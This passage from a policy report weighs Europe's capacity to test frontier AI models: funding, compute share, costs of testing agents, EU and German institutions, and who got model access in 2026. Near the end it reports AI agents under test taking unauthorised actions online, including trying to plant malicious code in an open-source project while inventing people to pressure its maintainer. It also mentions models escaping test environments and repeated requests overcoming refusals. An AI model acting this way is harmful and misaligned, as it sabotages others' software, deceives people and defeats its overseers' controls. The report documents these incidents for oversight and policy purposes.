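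These figures are limited because an acknowledgement doesn't show the size of a grant, and a paper may have several funders. They compare only philanthropic funders, so they don't show how much American money there is compared with Horizon Europe (the EU's research programme) or national research councils. It is also unclear how many of the 120 papers came from continental Europe.

Still, dependence on one large funder is risky for the field, because a change in that funder's priorities would affect many groups at once. A non-profit with seven or eight staff might have to close if it lost a grant, whereas ETH Zurich could easily survive because the Swiss Confederation pays most of its budget. SaferAI and CeSIA have also received money from the British government, so they don't rely entirely on donations.

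Foreign funders also influence which questions researchers study. An American foundation may have little interest in how to test compliance with a particular article of the AI Act, although the AI Office needs to know. But a group with American money can criticise the Commission without worrying about its next EU grant. European governments would do better to add their own funding than to discourage foreign grants, because fewer grants would mean fewer researchers.

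### Where the 5% figure comes from

According to CFG, Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. CFG's source is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI. The study measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Its figures for March 2025 are:

| | H100-equivalents | Share of the three |
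|---|---|---|
| United States | 850,000 | 84% |
| China | 110,000 | 11% |
| European Union | 50,000 | 5% |

The 5% matches the EU's share of these three, but its share of the world is slightly lower. The US has around 75% of all capacity in the study's dataset, which implies a world total of about 1.13 million H100-equivalents and an EU share of roughly 4.4%. These estimates are approximate because the two American figures use slightly different measures of performance.

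The dataset is a bigger source of uncertainty. It covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and a single new system can noticeably change a region's share. It probably covers government machines better than company ones, so if public machines make up more of Europe's capacity than of America's, Europe's true share is lower than the reported figure. The figure also excludes Switzerland, although CFG applies it to Europe as a whole.

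The EU's planned "AI Gigafactories" would hold about 500,000 advanced chips in total, according to CFG. The EU's capacity in March 2025, adjusted for the dataset's low coverage, was perhaps 250,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. If each new chip were only as powerful as an H100, the plan would double or triple that capacity. But other regions are building too, so Europe's share of global computing power could stay small.

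Europe's share of computing capacity is a poor measure of its ability to test models. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, but testers of a closed model pay the developer to run it on the developer's computers or in a rented cloud. Local capacity matters more for interpretability research on large open models. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was too big for the server in Ansbach.

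### What it costs to test an agent

The fees for testing an agent are easy to estimate:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × average price per attempt

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* allowed up to 50 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt. These attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A university that combined the two set-ups would pay about 70 × 5 × $10 = $3,500 to test one model. Even at $60 per attempt, the total would be $21,000.

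The university might also want to know whether the model can carry out a long attack without help. UK AISI tests this by giving most models ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten would cost about $850. Together, the two tests would cost about $4,350, well under a tenth of the annual salary at the lower end of AISI's usual range.

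Comparing many models quickly becomes expensive. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. That paid for only one run of each combination of model and surrounding software, as Ndzomga (2026) notes in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*. Using data from the same leaderboard, Ndzomga found that the median cost of testing one agent once on seven of these benchmarks was about $800.

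| Study | Calculation | Fees |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, once through seven benchmarks | Sum of median costs | About $800 |
| One model on a simulated network | 10 × $85 | $850 |
| One model on 70 hacking tasks | 70 × 5 × $10 | $3,500 |
| Ten models on the same 70 tasks | 10 × $3,500 | $35,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 21,730 runs at about $1.84 | About $40,000 |
| The same leaderboard with five runs of each combination | 5 × $40,000 | About $200,000 |

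A university department can afford any of the first three from an ordinary research budget, and probably the fourth as a special project. Few departments could pay for the last one, or for a new edition every time a developer releases a model. Ndzomga found that the cost of one coding task ranged from $0.08 to $32.00, depending on the model and the software around it.

Mistakes and trial runs add to the cost. In *EarlyEval* (2026), running the most expensive of three frontier models once through a benchmark of coding tasks with images cost more than $2,200. Doing so two dozen times during development would cost over $50,000.

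### Saving money without missing the danger

Ndzomga's method makes these tests cheaper by keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because a task that nearly every agent passes or fails does little to separate good agents from bad ones. The information from a task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This value is 0.25 for a task that half the agents solve and about 0.05 for one that 5% solve. The method removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and still ranks agents reliably, but it predicts their actual scores much less reliably.

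This suits a company choosing between two products but is risky for a government. Officials want to know whether a new model can do something dangerous that earlier models could not, but the tasks the method removes include those that no earlier agent solved.

Limiting how many tokens an agent can use has a similar drawback. In AISI's study, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled, so each further gain took twice as many tokens as the one before. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A university that could only afford the lower limit might wrongly conclude that a model was harmless. But these results are for hacking tasks, and the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

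Even so, a lot of good evaluation work is cheap. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running all of AgentDojo's security cases on GPT-4o cost about $35 at 2024 prices, and that the ordinary tasks cost another $4. A full PostTrainBench evaluation takes at most 280 hours on one H100, or about $840 at an assumed $3 an hour, plus the fees for using the agent. Researchers in Tübingen proved a theorem about AI judges, which is work that takes hardly any computing power.

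Open-weight models make it even cheaper to practise testing for dangerous capabilities. AISI found that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. A long run on the simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress. Safeguards rarely interfered, and repeating a request overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals. CISPA or ETH Zurich could therefore build a record in this kind of testing without a developer's permission.

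They would still have to build the tasks, because AISI keeps many of its own private. A realistic network needs security experts to design it and engineers to keep it running, and their salaries would probably far exceed the model fees. A European government that wants more frontier testing should therefore fund permanent engineering posts before buying more chips.

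## What counterparts ask for, and who got access in 2026

Even a well-staffed European group can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to share it. Regulators and industry groups have said they mainly expect technical skill, security and independence from testers. But access decisions in 2026 seem to have depended at least as much on relations with the US government. In September, even UK AISI did not have access to one of Anthropic's models.

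### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice's requirement for independent testing has two exceptions, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it can't find any despite reasonable efforts.

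Evaluators need relevant technical expertise, which can be academic or professional, and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. Years of published research at ETH Zurich could therefore help a group qualify, but they don't replace a secure place to work. In return, the developer must give evaluators adequate access, for example to:

- the model's activations and gradients
- its logits, the raw scores from which it picks each next word
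- its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering
- the version with the fewest safeguards

A group that qualified as an evaluator could in principle apply an interpretability method such as RelP to a closed model if it had access to the model's activations and gradients. Developers often give outside testers much less access than this, which makes the tests less rigorous.

The second exception limits how much the Code can help European testers. If qualified evaluators are scarce, a developer may be able to release a model without one, and these conditions don't stop it from choosing only American evaluators.

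As of July, the AI Office had not settled what "qualified" and "independent" mean. In a call for experts for a workshop on the subject, the European Commission described these requirements as critical to the credibility of the whole framework. The independence requirement could be a problem for small groups that do advisory work. SaferAI, for example, helped G42 write its safety policy, so a strict rule might stop it from evaluating G42's models.

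### The EU's planned evaluation capacity

In its July action plan, the European Commission announced a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity for AI models in 2027. The capacity must cover cybersecurity, where the Commission thinks Europe could lead, and should give early warning of dangers in other fields such as biotechnology. The Commission wants it to build on expertise in the member states, which could let CISPA or a Tübingen group take part. The announcement does not specify a host, budget or staff size.

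Developers could use the capacity to meet their obligations under the Code, and its findings would also help the AI Office, which can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The capacity would not certify that a model complies with the law. A developer might still prefer METR because it has no ties to the regulator, but any available METR report would also reach the AI Office, which reduces that advantage.

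The Commission planned two other projects for the last quarter of 2026. One is a secure platform, run by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's research centre, where organisations can try out models for cyber defence. They pay their own costs and need their own access to the models, so the platform doesn't help groups without access.

The other project is a "blueprint" for access to models with advanced hacking skills. It would set out criteria for different kinds of European organisation, including research groups, and explain how developers can share such models safely. But it creates no new obligations, so developers can still refuse access. The Commission also wants a plan in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access. Events in Britain showed within three months that this concern was realistic.

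The Commission points out that testing a model for use in cyber defence takes different skills from evaluating its risks. A defender needs to know whether the model reliably finds and fixes weaknesses, while an evaluator needs to know the worst that somebody could do with it and whether the developer's safeguards would prevent that. Good work on the platform would therefore be only modest evidence that a group could evaluate a frontier model.

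### What Germany's new institute needs

Germany's National Security Council decided in June to create an AI institute. The institute has since started work in Berlin as AISI Deutschland, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, says he wants world-class experts who can quickly test new models such as Claude Mythos and advise the government on them (dpa-AFX, *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*).

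The German digital industry association Bitkom has published the most detailed list of what this would take. In Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), UK AISI is the model for almost everything. The main conditions for testing on equal terms with developers are:

- a technical head with a top international reputation, hired first so that others will follow
- research good enough for the world's leading AI conferences
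- secure, powerful computers, without which developers won't share their models
- freedom to hire people and obtain computing power quickly
- at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, released only as the institute succeeds in hiring top people
- no regulatory powers

Bitkom makes an unusually direct case for academic papers. It argues that UK AISI's conference papers, a study in the journal *Science* and its practical skill lead developers to share unreleased models with it voluntarily, because the developers benefit from its competence.

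This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Groups in Zurich and Tübingen publish at the same conferences, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named them as testers of an unreleased model. UK AISI also has more than 250 staff, a budget of over €76 million a year and the support of a government whose prime minister personally helped to recruit its first experts. Developers may care mainly about these staff, and the papers may just be a result of having them. Bitkom also has an interest, because its members include nearly all the big global technology companies, which would presumably rather deal with a research laboratory than with another regulator.

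Besides industry's preferences, another reason to keep the institute separate from regulation is that it could lose access to models if it is linked to regulators, as Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. Its first staff come from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency, and both agencies have enforcement powers. If a developer shares a model in confidence and the institute finds a serious flaw, the Network Agency could learn of it and ask the European Commission to act against the developer. A developer that foresees this may decide not to share the model.

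They therefore suggest that the institute pass only general findings to the two agencies, without details about any one developer. The German government has since described the institute as non-regulatory.

Such a wall has a drawback. Wählisch (2026) argues in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that without a formal route from a test result to action, an institute can do impressive research that changes nothing. He wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand a correction and when the BSI, the Network Agency or the AI Office must get involved. The two proposals conflict, but a compromise seems possible. The institute could keep ordinary findings confidential and agree with developers beforehand on a short list of dangers that it would always report.

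It is also unclear how much of the institute's work will concern frontier models. The BSI is to handle attacks and misuse, while the Network Agency is to handle unintended errors. dpa-AFX's examples of such errors are a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical system that misses a tumour. Those subjects are worthwhile, but expertise in them wouldn't give Anthropic much reason to share its next model. Pralle and colleagues note that until Germany has built up its own capacity, it depends on what partner institutes abroad are willing to tell it.

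### What developers say about their own conditions

Developers have been less open about what they look for in a partner. The European Commission complains that companies often don't say which criteria they use to grant access to restricted models, or how an organisation can apply.

Anthropic did state one condition for access in September, when it told UK AISI that Claude Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. ETH Zurich could not meet this condition however many good papers it published, because it is not a U.S. organization.

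The AI Office in Brussels may already have better information. It asked the largest developers how they use external experts to test their models, and the companies replied, EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Her officials were still analysing the answers in November. Even a short public summary would help European groups see which skills developers pay for and whether they have asked anyone on the continent.

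### Who got access, and when

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, and UK AISI publishes test results within six days |
| June | Anthropic agrees in principle to give ENISA access to Mythos |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI has already tested |
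| By 10 September | ENISA has access to both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | News outlets report that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities have reviewed them |
| October | The White House reportedly reverses course, and Britain says UK AISI is testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon |
| November | UK AISI is among the named testers of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

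In April, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of its simulated attack on a company network. Farrell recounts that the British government wrote to business leaders about the danger two days after AISI published the results. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, AISI tested the Mythos series before release, so the work probably took longer than the six days between Anthropic's announcement and AISI's publication.

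ENISA waited much longer. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament asked for the agency to get access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing because of the short notice. The French technology site Clubic puts the wait at five months, counting from the April announcement. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) gives three months, counting from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. The second figure is fairer for Mythos 5, since the April announcement was about Mythos Preview, an earlier version. By the time ENISA's access became public, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1.

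ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release. ENISA has also tested models from the French developer Mistral to see how well they find, fix and exploit security flaws (ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026)).

Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute hadn't received the model. He added that Anthropic had given it to nobody outside the United States, and that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

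Politico then reported the White House's request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A US official said the government wanted to ensure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partner countries. In October the White House gave way after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

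Some of these events have better support than others. De Zoete's letter is good evidence for what AISI did and didn't receive in September. Narayan himself announced the tests of Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported. The White House's request and its reversal rest mainly on unnamed officials and press reports, so the exact terms are uncertain.

### Competence, legal power or politics?

A developer may give a tester access to a model because the tester is competent, because the law gives the tester's government some leverage, or because the tester's government is on good terms with the developer's. The most useful comparisons are those in which most of these factors stayed the same.

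| Comparison | Largely unchanged | Different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and Anthropic, April and September | AISI's competence, its lack of legal power | US policy on sharing models abroad, the model | Access to Mythos Preview, none to Mythos 5.1 |
| UK AISI in September, two developers | AISI's competence, British-American relations | Developer and model | No Mythos 5.1, but early access to GPT-6 Astra |
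| ENISA in September, two developers | ENISA's competence, EU law | Developer, and how widely it released the model | A three-month wait for Mythos 5, about a week for GPT-6 Astra |
| UK AISI and ENISA, April | Developer and model | Competence, law, politics and earlier contacts | Results within six days for AISI, no access for ENISA |

Competence doesn't guarantee access. UK AISI was almost certainly no worse at testing in September than in April, yet it didn't get access to Mythos 5.1. California-based METR did test the model, which fits Anthropic's explanation that only American organisations could have it.

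Competence may still be necessary for testing before release. ENISA is a weak counterexample because it received both models after release, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named it as a pre-release tester. It also had an obvious use for them in finding weaknesses in European systems. A developer might share a model for that purpose with an agency whose judgement on catastrophic risks it would not seek.

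Legal power isn't necessary for access either. Britain has no law that forces developers to share their models, and AISI still got access months before ENISA. The EU's powers may have helped ENISA, though. Since August, the Commission has been able to request access to a model for evaluation, and ENISA received Mythos 5 about a month later. Anthropic had agreed to this in principle in June, before those powers applied, but it knew they were coming, so the timing doesn't show whether they influenced its decision.

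Clubic presents ENISA's access as one of the first uses of Article 55 of the AI Act. That is doubtful, because Article 55 sets out developers' duties, while the power to demand access belongs to the Commission. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026), a news agency report, describes negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic, which suggests a voluntary agreement. The Commission hasn't said whether political pressure made a difference.

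The law is also weakest before a model's release, when access matters most. Developers don't need EU approval to release a general-purpose model. Farrell argues that the AI Act applies even during early training if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU. Other specialists think the Act doesn't cover accidents in pre-release tests, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market.

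Until the Commission or a court settles this, the AI Office can't rely on the law to see a model before release. It may have no power over a developer that keeps a restricted model off the European market. So far the Commission has only asked for information. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from their test environments, and Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

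Political relations explain the British case best. AISI's skills and legal position didn't change, but US policy apparently did, and AISI regained access after the two governments talked. Earlier in the year, according to Business Standard, Washington had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A rule like that could exclude even a German citizen who works for an American tester.

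But British-American relations alone don't explain why AISI got access to one model and not the other in the same month. The US official said that American review came first for every new frontier model, yet AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. US authorities may have already reviewed Astra, or OpenAI and Anthropic may have understood the policy differently.

A security lapse at AISI may be another reason for caution. In July, AI agents AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. Wählisch describes how AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and wasn't actively watching it. AISI discovered and disclosed the incident itself. The incident probably wasn't the main reason for Anthropic's decision, because Anthropic excluded every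 organisation outside the US, including those with no such incident. OpenAI worked with AISI on Astra at around the same time.

### What so few cases can't separate

The April comparison between AISI and ENISA matters most to continental Europe, but it is also the least informative. Britain had more experienced testers, closer ties to Washington and years of contact with the developers. Any of these could explain the gap in access, and they reinforce each other. Good political relations help an institute get access to its first model, testing that model improves its staff's skills, and skilled staff give developers a reason to work with the institute again.

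The public record also leaves out most refusals. If Anthropic turned down a request from Tübingen or Paris in 2026, neither side had much reason to announce it. No continental institute had AISI's skills but lacked its political ties, so there is no comparison to show how much those ties matter.

AISI Deutschland could become such a case. If it hires excellent testers and developers still delay its access, politics will look like the main obstacle. If access comes soon after the first good hires, Bitkom's argument will look stronger. The EU's evaluation capacity could show whether legal power secures access, but only if the Commission formally demands access to a model.

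Narayan, who had just won back access for Britain, was cautious about how long it would last. He said a country that depends on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If Britain can't be sure of keeping its access, a continental institute would be unwise to rely on American models alone. It could also gain experience by working with Mistral, as ENISA has, because Washington has much less say over what a French company shares. If Mistral's models are behind the American ones, the institute would learn less from them about the most dangerous capabilities, but it could still show that it works quickly and keeps secrets.

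### Which indicators matter to which counterpart

Developers probably value a record of confidential tests most, but a group needs access to build one. METR and UK AISI keep getting access partly because they have had it before. A new European group would do better to start with secure facilities and well-known staff, because it can pay for both without needing a developer's permission.

Speed matters to governments as well as developers. Britain could warn its businesses eight days after the Mythos announcement only because AISI had its results ready. A university that published a more careful study six months later might learn more about the model, but its results would come too late for such a warning.

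The table adds relations with Washington to the other indicators because the events of September are hard to explain without them.

| Indicator | Counterpart it matters to | Evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at leading conferences | Developers, possibly | Bitkom credits UK AISI's research with helping it get unreleased models, but Zurich and Tübingen have papers and no recorded access | Weak |
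| Citations | None known | Neither the stated requirements nor the reports on access mention them | None found |
| Use of a group's benchmarks | Developers and the AI Office, as users | Anthropic reports results on Swiss benchmarks, and the AI Office pays contractors to adapt public tests | Good for usefulness, weak for standing |
| Past confidential tests | Developers | UK AISI and METR test one release after another | Fairly good, but partly circular |
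| Secure facilities and confidentiality | Developers and the AI Office | The Code of Practice requires both, and Bitkom treats secure computers as a condition for access | Good as a requirement, although UK AISI has kept working with developers since its July incident |
| Speed | Governments and developers | Britain acted on UK AISI's results within days, and Germany's digital minister wants quick tests | Good for governments, moderate for developers |
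| Staff reputation | Governments, and probably developers | Bitkom wants a famous technical head before anything else, and researchers from Tübingen and SaferAI led chapters of the International AI Safety Report | Moderate |
| Relations with Washington | American developers and the US government | Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 inside the US, and Britain reportedly regained access by lobbying the White House | Fairly strong, but from very few cases |
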